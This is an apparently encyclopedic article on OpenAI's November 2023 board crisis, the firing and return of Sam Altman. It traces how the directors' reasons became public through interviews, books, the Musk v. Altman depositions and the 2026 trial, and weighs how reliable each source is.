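# Later disclosures and competing histories of the 2023 OpenAI crisis

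## The November 2023 crisis and how its records became public

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him in a short statement of lacking candour but giving no example. Employees, investors and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, pressed for his return. By 22 November the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats.

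The directors said very little at the time about their reasons for the firing. Former directors later gave interviews, and journalists published books and a long magazine investigation. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, then made sworn testimony and private messages public. These accounts overlap a good deal but conflict on who initiated the firing and why. Weighing them takes some knowledge of who sat on the board, what happened each day, and how each piece of evidence became public.

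### The board and what it controlled

Altman, Musk and nine others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk left the board in February 2018, and the following year OpenAI began building a business arm that could accept investment. By 2023 the board of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled several companies, including OpenAI Global, LLC, a "capped-profit" company whose investors could earn returns only up to a set limit. Microsoft owned a minority stake in OpenAI Global but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had chosen this structure to keep investors from taking control, so the directors had a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and no shareholder could vote them out.

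Nine people sat on the board at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody had filled their seats by November. Of the six directors who remained, three worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of the company and chairman of the board
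- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist

The other three, the independent directors, did not:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University

OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. On the six-member board, the three independent directors needed a fourth vote, and since Altman and Brockman were close allies, only Sutskever could realistically provide it. On the earlier nine-member board, the same four people would have been one vote short. Later accounts discuss Sutskever at such length, including the 52-page memo on Altman that he sent to the independent directors that autumn, in large part because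 they needed his vote.

### The five days

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document removing Altman, which is dated Thursday 16 November, the day before the public heard of the decision.

Around noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Grand Prix, and learned that the board had fired him. He had five to ten minutes' notice. Sutskever told Brockman on a second call, and the board then published its statement. The directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two other researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon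 Sidor, resigned too. Sutskever defended the decision at an all-staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Microsoft had received almost no warning, and its share price fell.

By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. According to press reports that weekend, they agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but let a deadline pass without a deal. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, planned to rehire both men. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, after at least two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down. Shear said he would investigate how Altman's removal had come about. Dozens of employees announced their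 resignations in response to his appointment.

Microsoft said on Monday 20 November that it would hire Altman, Brockman and the researchers who had followed them to lead a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who was still a board member and who publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions.

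The letter is good evidence that the directors had little support inside the company by Monday. It is much weaker evidence about whether they had cause to fire Altman, because most signers had seen no more of the case against him than the public had. They also had money at stake, since the firing had put in doubt a sale of OpenAI shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion.

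The two sides reached agreement late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, already the 22nd on the east coast. Altman returned as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a new interim board whose other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four signatories to stay. Altman and Brockman gave up their claim to board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out.

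In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had concluded that the old board acted within its discretion after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI said the firm had also found that concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development did not drive the board's decision. OpenAI published a summary but no full report, and Altman rejoined the board.

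### From silence to a public record

The main disclosures came in this order:

- **May 2024.** Toner explained the board's reasons at length in a podcast interview, the fullest account from any of the four signatories up to then.
- **May 2025.** The journalists Karen Hao and Keach Hagey each published a book, Hao on OpenAI and Hagey on Altman.
- **1 October 2025.** Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. The transcript became public about a month later.
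- **November 2025.** Musk's side disclosed more case files, with private messages among them. In one, from February 2023, Altman asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk publicly.
- **April 2026.** *The New Yorker* published an investigation that drew on internal documents about Altman.
- **28 April to 14 May 2026.** Witnesses testified in open court in Oakland, and the lawyers closed their cases.

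Later items on this list can date from closer to the events than earlier ones. Toner spoke six months after the firing, when everyone involved had a reputation to defend. A text message from November 2023 that surfaced in 2026 was written before its sender knew how the week would end. The sender may have been bluffing or mistaken, but could not have been revising the story afterwards.

### Why a lawsuit about a charity turned up evidence on the firing

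OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. The *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025) has at least twenty-one numbered counts, including racketeering. Fortune (2026) reported that two claims remained by the eve of the trial. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that the defendants had used charitable gifts for other purposes. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that they had kept a benefit they had no right to.

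Neither claim mentions the events of November 2023, but those events came into the case partly because of the charitable-trust claim. If OpenAI was still essentially a charity, its nonprofit board had to be able to control the company. The clearest test of that control was the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, which collapsed in five days. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, had refused in January 2026 to dismiss the charitable-trust claim, although she called the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

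OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that Musk also asked for Altman and Brockman to lose their leadership roles, in addition to seeking the return of up to $150 billion to the nonprofit and the unwinding of the for-profit company. Seeking Altman's removal gave Musk a strong reason to call as witnesses the directors who had fired Altman in 2023.

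The case depended mostly on whom the jurors believed. The promises in dispute were years old, and after two weeks of testimony a columnist in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had seen no conclusive document. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the trial, like many others, "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, therefore attacked Altman's honesty, and for this he needed witnesses like the colleagues and directors who had accused Altman of dishonesty in 2023. Under cross-examination, according to OPB, Altman said he believed he was trustworthy, acknowledged that there had been times in his life when he had not told the truth, and agreed that he had heard people say business associates called him a liar. In his closing argument, Molo told the jurors that if they could not trust Altman, the defendants "cannot win". Bloomberg's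 *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, answered that every other important witness and all the documents backed Altman, and that nothing and nobody backed Musk.

Musk runs a competing AI company, and OpenAI has called his suit baseless harassment. His lawyers had a large say in which documents from 2023 the public saw and which questions witnesses had to answer, and they chose with Altman's credibility in mind. When Molo asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as an expert witness, the judge ruled that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the trial. The court record therefore contains more about whether Altman told the truth than about how worried his colleagues were about AI, and at least some of that imbalance is a result of the lawsuit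 rather than the firing itself.

### What depositions and exhibits are

During discovery, the pretrial stage of an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and can compel outsiders to hand over documents and answer questions. Messages on a former employee's phone can therefore end up in a court file even though that employee is not suing anyone.

A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath before trial. Lawyers ask the questions without a judge in the room, a court reporter takes down every word, and a false answer can count as perjury. The witness's own lawyer and lawyers for the other parties may object, but the witness usually has to answer anyway, unless the question touches something protected, such as legal advice. The judge decides later which answers a jury may hear, so a transcript often contains guesses and things the witness only heard from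 someone else. The oath requires the witness to report honestly what that person said, but that person may have been wrong.

An exhibit is a document or message, such as an email, a screenshot or a set of notes, that one side enters as evidence. Lawyers attach exhibits to their written arguments or show them to witnesses, and the public can generally read them unless the judge agrees to seal or black out parts. A witness may confirm that an exhibit is genuine, which settles who wrote it and roughly when. An authentic memo that accuses a colleague of lying proves that its author made the accusation, but it takes other evidence to establish whether the colleague lied.

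### The verdict and its aftermath

The trial lasted three weeks and included hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims, finding that he had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

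The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered the questions about timing and never reached the allegations. Musk had filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024. OpenAI argued that this was too late because any harm to him dated from before 5 August 2021 for the first count and before 5 August 2022 for the second. The American Bazaar gives 14 November 2021 as the date for a third count, which concerned Microsoft's alleged part in the breach. The latest of these dates is fifteen months before the board dismissed Altman.

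The verdict therefore settles nothing about the firing, since the jury made no finding on whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they had treated him fairly. OpenAI's victory neither confirms Altman's account of 2023 nor discredits the testimony and documents that Musk's lawyers obtained. Each piece of that evidence has to be judged on its own merits.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had already hinted that he would struggle there, because the date the limitations period expired is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report from 26 November, still gives the May defeat as the outcome and mentions no decision on appeal.

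More documents may still emerge from the same court. Musk's antitrust claims, which accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of stifling competition through their alliance, were not part of the spring trial. On the day of the verdict, Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, described both sides as turning to a possible second phase on those claims, and doubted that the trial testimony had made them easier to prove. Gonzalez Rogers then appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). A few days later, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that could get the claims a hearing, but noted the judge's scepticism.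 If the claims are heard, Microsoft's conduct during the five days could plausibly come up again.

In a separate suit, two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear the case in March 2027. This suit has much less to do with OpenAI's old board, and the lawyers involved have little obvious reason to revisit the events of November 2023.

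## What the former directors said, in interviews and under oath

Of the four directors who signed the document removing Altman, Helen Toner has said the most in public about their reasons. She and Tasha McCauley also answered lawyers' questions under oath for *Musk v. Altman*. Since December 2023, their main explanation has remained that they could no longer believe what Altman told them. But their testimony is much more specific than the interviews, and some of its details reflect poorly on the directors.

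### The first explanations and OpenAI's reply

About two weeks after Altman's return, Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* that his firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She would not discuss the incidents behind it.

Toner said much more on *The TED AI Show*, a podcast, on 28 May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her examples were the release of ChatGPT, Altman's ownership of a startup fund, his statements about safety processes, and an attempt to push her off the board. She also described two executives who had complained about him to the directors. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single incident.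 She said that after years of this, all four directors who fired him had stopped believing him.

An argument built on many incidents is hard to test. Showing that one was harmless doesn't weaken the argument much, because Toner had already conceded that each had a possible innocent explanation. But several weak examples don't necessarily make a strong case, so it makes sense to check them one at a time.

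Days before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley argued in a joint article in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They also wrote that senior leaders at OpenAI had privately complained to the board of a toxic culture of lying under Altman. The article used the firing as evidence for outside regulation, so both women now had a reason beyond their own reputations to want readers to accept their account.

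OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment on the podcast, and it referred PYMNTS to an earlier statement. In that statement, Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, said he was disappointed that Toner was still revisiting the matter. He cited the WilmerHale review's finding that safety worries had not caused the firing and pointed to the employees' support for Altman, but did not address her individual examples.

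Taylor's main point contradicts Toner less than it may seem, because Toner herself had said in 2023 that the issue was trust. A director can think a product is safe and still object to being told falsely that it passed a safety review. McCauley later testified that Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the firing, and that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about him. She also recalled, with a lot of hedging, that Taylor had told D'Angelo in an interview for a board seat that he had known Altman for a very long time.

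### ChatGPT and the startup fund

Toner and McCauley gave depositions in 2025. The court unsealed parts of the transcripts in January 2026, and *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) then published extracts. Jurors in Oakland watched recordings of both women on 6 and 7 May. The public therefore has a selection of the testimony, made first by the lawyers and then by reporters.

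On the podcast, Toner said nobody had told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated this under oath and added that she had seen screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She took the episode as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

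Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and knew about the release, so the complaint is about the outside directors. One of them, Shivon Zilis, backed Toner's account in court. Zilis said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that something so big had happened without any communication to it, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge noticed that some of Zilis's answers on the stand differed slightly from her deposition. Her testimony supports Toner's account, but less strongly than that of a witness with no tie to either side.

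The importance of the episode is harder to judge. Before the release, people inside OpenAI had called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", and developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. If managers expected a minor release, their failure to notify the outside directors looks more like neglect than concealment. Toner's remark that she was used to being uninformed fits that reading fairly well. The episode supports the complaint about poor oversight that she made under oath, but it is weak evidence that Altman lied.

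The OpenAI Startup Fund is a stronger example. It invests in young companies, and OpenAI's engineers also helped some of them. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even while he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

She said in her deposition that the directors found out after a dinner where founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts of interest with OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to ask about the structure, and the replies revealed that Altman was the owner. The directors first worried about fairness to investors, because OpenAI was contributing to companies whose profits might go elsewhere. They later became concerned that Altman had kept quiet about his own position.

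Toner's wording is a little loose. She told the lawyers that Altman was, "as I understand it", the owner of the fund, and then referred to his "financial stake" in it, but a person can legally own a fund without having a right to its profits. A stake in the fund would also differ from a stake in OpenAI itself, although the fund depended on OpenAI's help and name. The failure to disclose is the better-supported part of the charge, because Toner was on the board that received D'Angelo's email and so knew directly what Altman had and hadn't told the directors before then.

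### Safety reviews

As her third example, Toner said that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left the directors unable to judge how well those processes worked. She did not name a product or a date while listing her examples, so this one was almost impossible for listeners to check.

McCauley's deposition supplies some of both. The extract that Heath published concerns six incidents, several of them involving the deployment safety board (DSB), the internal OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed risky model releases. A lawyer put each incident to McCauley and asked whether it was one of those that led to the firing:

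- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. (The question implies that this was untrue.)
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the DSB's review.
- He did not inform the board before ChatGPT's release.
- He falsely reported McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.
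- He falsely said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need DSB review.

McCauley agreed that all six reasons had played a part, but the wording was the lawyer's, and most of her answers were "yes" or little more. On the first, she said only that the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns". On the last, she said the directors had seen screenshots "to that effect", so she was relying on material someone else had supplied. The list omits the startup fund, so it can't be a complete account of the directors' reasons.

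Business Insider's trial report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026) combined the last incident with the Indian one, making it appear that Altman had misquoted the lawyers about a launch in India. In the deposition, these are separate events involving different models. Of these incidents, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* mentioned only the deployment of GPT-4 in India, which it described as one of the red flags that led to the firing.

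Three of McCauley's six incidents concern safety reviews, but in each of them the directors objected to what Altman had said, or left unsaid, about a review. None of the six is a claim that a model was dangerous. This helps reconcile McCauley's account with Toner's statement to *The Wall Street Journal* that the firing was not about AI safety. Toner also doesn't seem to have thought very highly of the reviews themselves. In the recording that the jurors watched, she described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

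### "No one single cause"

Toner testified that the grounds for the firing were broader than lying. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying that the directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern involved Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that she also accused him of manipulating board processes and of management failings. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

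Readers who followed the trial through the live updates by Field and Lopatto (2026) may have come away with a different idea, because Lopatto summarised the firing in one short post as primarily a matter of Altman's interests in the startup fund. That summary is hard to reconcile with Toner's quoted words, which deserve more weight than a post typed during a hearing.

The charge of resisting oversight is the main thing the depositions add to the podcast, and Toner backed it with three episodes from 2023.

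The first was an attempt to remove D'Angelo. His company, Quora, offered a product called Poe that gave users access to language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. The board had already discussed conflicts of interest in detail and decided that a conflict was unacceptable only if the director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. In April 2023 Altman nevertheless emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication difficulties inside the company.

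Toner then persuaded Altman by phone to discuss the communication problem with D'Angelo before going any further. She later learned that Altman had either never done so or had complained to D'Angelo only that Poe used models from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active since seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022.

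WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* (2026) reported that Brockman told the jury he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least excluding him from some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. A director whose company sells a rival chatbot has a real conflict of interest, whatever the board had agreed about training models. Toner's testimony is good evidence that Altman and Brockman ignored an agreed standard and gave shifting reasons. Her view of their motive is an inference, though a reasonable one.

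The second episode was the search for new directors. OpenAI considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with the lawyer's suggestion that Altman had dragged his feet, and said he had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety researcher. She recalled that his own candidates mostly came from commercial startups. Directors can disagree in good faith about what a board needs, so this episode on its own is weak evidence about Altman's honesty, but it helps explain why the board still had empty seats in November.

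Toner's last example was a proposed campaign contribution to Will Hurd, who had left the board that year. She said Altman wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars while still expecting Hurd to return as a director. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner objected that he had considered it at all, which to her showed "total disregard for the board's independence". Altman deceived nobody in this account, since he told the directors about the plan.

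### What McCauley added, and what the oath brought out

McCauley joined the board in November 2018, before Toner. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which has the fullest report of her recorded testimony, described her as nervous and at times halting. She said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She sorted the directors' worries into "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She said Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events", which according to Business Insider came every few months.

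Her most quoted charge was that dishonesty had spread from Altman to others at OpenAI. Field and Lopatto reported her as saying that colleagues were copying his behaviour, so that there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". In the Mendocino Voice's slightly weaker version, the board "was hearing about" a toxic culture. The difference matters because McCauley did not work at OpenAI. She could know at first hand what Altman told the board, but she depended largely on employees to learn about the general atmosphere in the offices. The 2024 article in *The Economist* had attributed the same complaint to senior leaders, which is probably more careful.

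According to Gizmodo's report of the podcast, Toner described two executives who came to the board in October 2023 with screenshots and said that Altman could not, or would not, change. In her deposition, she said the decision began when Sutskever approached her. According to Field, she also said that his and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Sutskever and Murati are very likely the two executives she described on the podcast.

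Sutskever testified that he first discussed the problems with the independent directors, and that either D'Angelo or all three of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. This complicates the version in which the evidence came to them unprompted. The two versions can both be true, since he may have brought the complaint and they may have asked for the proof. But his testimony means that the independent directors were by then gathering evidence as well as reacting to what executives brought them.

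Field and Lopatto reported that, under questioning from the other side, Toner testified that the directors had given neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to tell his side of the story. They also had not pulled the two men's personnel files or asked Microsoft or any other investor or customer for input. Toner sometimes smiled at these questions with what looked like annoyance. These unflattering admissions are among the most reliable parts of her testimony, because she had no obvious reason to invent them.

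### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on safety. It credited Anthropic with delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. According to Hetzner, the paper enraged Altman.

Toner complained on the podcast that Altman then "started lying to other board members" in an effort to force her out. She also thought the press had overplayed the episode. It happened in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him, so in her account it confirmed doubts they already had.

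According to Lopatto's report of the trial, the alleged lie was Altman's claim to Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, which that director denied saying. Heath's extract identifies the director as McCauley. She agreed under oath that Altman had misrepresented her as saying Toner should obviously leave, and that this was one of the incidents that led to his firing.

McCauley's opinion would have been so useful to Altman partly because removing a director took four of the six votes. Brockman testified, without giving a reason, that he had supported removing Toner. If Sutskever also agreed, Altman needed one more vote, from either McCauley or D'Angelo. With Toner gone, the three directors who worked at OpenAI would have outnumbered the two who did not.

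Sutskever said he had discussed Toner's possible departure from the board with Altman and had expressed support for it "at least at one point". OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him about Toner's paper shortly after a series of questions on Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic. He remembered that the paper had praised Anthropic but not what it had criticised. He had thought it strange for Toner to publish it, and called doing so "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a member of OpenAI's board.

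One of the four people who soon afterwards voted to fire Altman had also thought the paper close to improper, which weakens any suggestion that his objection to it was merely a pretext. A chief executive may also reasonably want a director to leave after she publicly compares the company unfavourably with a competitor. These points have much less bearing on Toner's charge that Altman lied about McCauley's opinion, because he could have had a good reason for wanting Toner gone and still have lied.

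McCauley denies having said that Toner should go, and she is the best possible witness to her own words. The evidence of what Altman told Sutskever is weaker, because only those two men took part in the conversation. When Eddy asked Sutskever what he and Altman had said about Toner leaving, he answered that he did not remember the specifics. McCauley and Toner presumably learned of Altman's remark from Sutskever or from something he wrote. The charge that Altman lied is plausible, and McCauley's sworn denial gives it weight, but an honest misunderstanding between Altman and Sutskever remains possible.

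### Why the directors acted in secret and then said so little

Toner said on the podcast that the directors acted in secret because they believed that as soon as Altman had "any inkling" of a move against him, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board before it could act. Sutskever independently gave a very similar reason for not sending Altman the memo. He said Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about Altman.

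The directors had grounds for this fear. By their account, Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo in April and was trying to remove Toner in late October. They also had exactly the four votes they needed, so Altman could have stopped them by changing one director's mind.

But the directors' reasoning was partly circular. They decided not to ask Altman for his side because they thought he would manipulate the process, and they thought so largely because of the incidents they would have been asking him about. A hearing would have been useless or worse if they were right about him, but secrecy removed the easiest way to find out whether they were wrong about some of the incidents. They could perhaps have checked a few of the charges, such as what the legal department had said about GPT-4 Turbo, without alerting Altman, although every extra person they asked would have increased the risk of a leak.

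The directors' silence after the firing is harder to explain. They did issue a second statement on Sunday 19 November, saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. It was stronger than Friday's statement but still gave no example. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Employees who heard this had no detailed account from the board to compare it with.

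Toner has given only part of the explanation. In December 2023 she accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" meant to get her to restore Altman, which suggests that she and her colleagues felt threatened while deciding what to say. On the podcast she said she could not share all her examples, but could discuss the attempt to remove her because the press had reported it so widely. She added that it was her first long interview since the investigation closed. A former director could easily have thought it unwise to argue her case in public while WilmerHale was still interviewing people.

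The directors probably also said little in public to protect their sources. Much of their evidence had come in confidence from Sutskever and Murati, and Sutskever had sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. The directors had just made Murati interim chief executive. Toner, who was scathing about Murati's conduct that week, complained under oath that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Unless Murati spoke up herself, the directors could hardly describe their best evidence without exposing her. This explanation is an inference from Toner's testimony, but it fits the vagueness of both public statements better than the theory that the board had no examples to give.

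### How far to believe them

Toner and McCauley have an interest in defending the decision, because it was reversed within days, they lost their board seats and they were heavily criticized. Their consistency since then is reassuring, but their accounts would also match in 2025 if they had agreed on a justification in 2023. Testifying under oath gave them a reason to be accurate, but hindsight and repeated retelling could still have affected what they said.

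The former directors are most reliable on what reached the board and what did not. They knew firsthand that they had heard about ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had never mentioned owning the fund. Emails about the fund and the April 2023 attempt against D'Angelo should exist, so a false account would have been risky. The directors are much less reliable on how Altman treated his executives and what he told employees about safety reviews, because they relied on the people who complained to them. They also had trouble judging motives. Toner, for example, treats Altman's failure to mention ChatGPT, his preference for commercial candidates and his offer to Hurd as signs of a single attitude towards the board, but an unsympathetic listener could explain each one separately.

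D'Angelo could settle several of these points. For example, he could confirm or correct Toner's secondhand account of what Altman did or didn't say to him in April 2023. He discovered who owned the fund, was the target of the April attempt, interviewed Taylor, probably asked Sutskever for the screenshots, and was the only signatory to keep his seat after the crisis. But in this testimony, we have only other people's recollections of him. Heath named seven of the main witnesses whose depositions the court had partly unsealed, and D'Angelo was not among them, although Heath did not present the list as complete. D'Angelo was still on OpenAI's board in May 2026, which gives him reasons to be discreet, and he did not immediately respond when WIRED asked him about Brockman's testimony.

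## Books and magazine investigations of 2025 and 2026

Two books published on 20 May 2025 had already covered many of the incidents described in Toner's and McCauley's depositions when parts of those depositions became public in January 2026. Keach Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman. Karen Hao, who used to work at the same newspaper, wrote *Empire of AI*, a history and critique of OpenAI. In April 2026, about three weeks before the trial opened, *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

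The books' largest contribution was to show how much of the case against Altman came from inside the company. Hagey and Hao both reported that two of his most senior colleagues, Sutskever and Murati, had complained to the directors about him. Many people in 2023 had assumed that outside directors turned against a chief executive whose colleagues supported him.

### Where the reporters got their information

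W. W. Norton, the publisher of *The Optimist*, says the book is based on more than two hundred interviews. These cover Altman's whole life, starting with his childhood in St. Louis, so many of the people Hagey interviewed probably had no firsthand knowledge of the firing. *The Wall Street Journal* published her account of the firing as an excerpt on 28 March 2025. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the excerpt is based on dozens of interviews with insiders.

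Hagey also had access to Altman, his family and his friends. The Economist's review of both books, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, described hers as "what could be called the authorised version", but added that it is not a hagiography.

Hao had no such access, and OpenAI kept her at arm's length, according to the same review. She relied on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, including executives, according to her adaptation of the book for *The Atlantic*, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, however, calls her one of the few journalists to gain access to OpenAI's inner world. Both descriptions can be right if employees spoke to her without the company's approval.

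Altman's cooperation gave Hagey his side of the story, but it also gave him a chance to soften her account. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers both books, found her sometimes too quick to let Altman have the last word, especially about the agreements that restricted what departing employees could say. Hao risked being too critical, because contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter whom their employer is avoiding, and her sources may have been unhappier than the staff as a whole.

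Farrow and Marantz had internal documents for their 16,000-word *New Yorker* article, which covers much more than the firing. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the documents included memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Anthropic. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast episode about the article from the legal site Lawfare, concentrates on possible fraud, safety at OpenAI, and the national security implications of Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

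### What Sutskever and Murati did

In Hagey's account, as Al-Sibai summarises it, the directors already had doubts about Altman because of the startup fund when Sutskever telephoned Toner, something he rarely did. He suggested that she talk to Murati, who described what she saw as Altman's toxic way of managing people. Sutskever told Toner about his own, similar concerns only after that. The discussions then spread to the other directors except Altman and Brockman, and the four signatories voted on a video call on 16 November.

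According to Al-Sibai, the other directors told Sutskever they had worried that he might be a spy testing their loyalty to Altman. This account counts against the idea that the independent directors had recruited Sutskever for their own plan, because they would have had little reason to suspect a trap if they had approached him first.

Some of this was public before Hagey's excerpt. The blogger thezvi noted in early 2024 that *The New York Times* had named Murati and Sutskever as major sources of the information that drove the board to act, and that Murati had strongly denied it. Hagey added the order of the conversations and much of their content. In her book, according to Transformer, Murati told Toner that Altman would "say whatever he needed to say" to get his way and, if that failed, would try to undermine the other person. According to the book, Sutskever was "terrified" that Altman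 would learn of their contact with the directors.

Transformer concludes that Murati and Sutskever, not the independent directors, instigated the firing. "Instigated" is probably too strong, because the directors had their own quarrel with Altman. In an interview recapped in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board", in which Altman often rejected other people's candidates and proposed his friends. Hao reported that the directors had found Altman less than forthcoming on a range of issues before Sutskever spoke to them.

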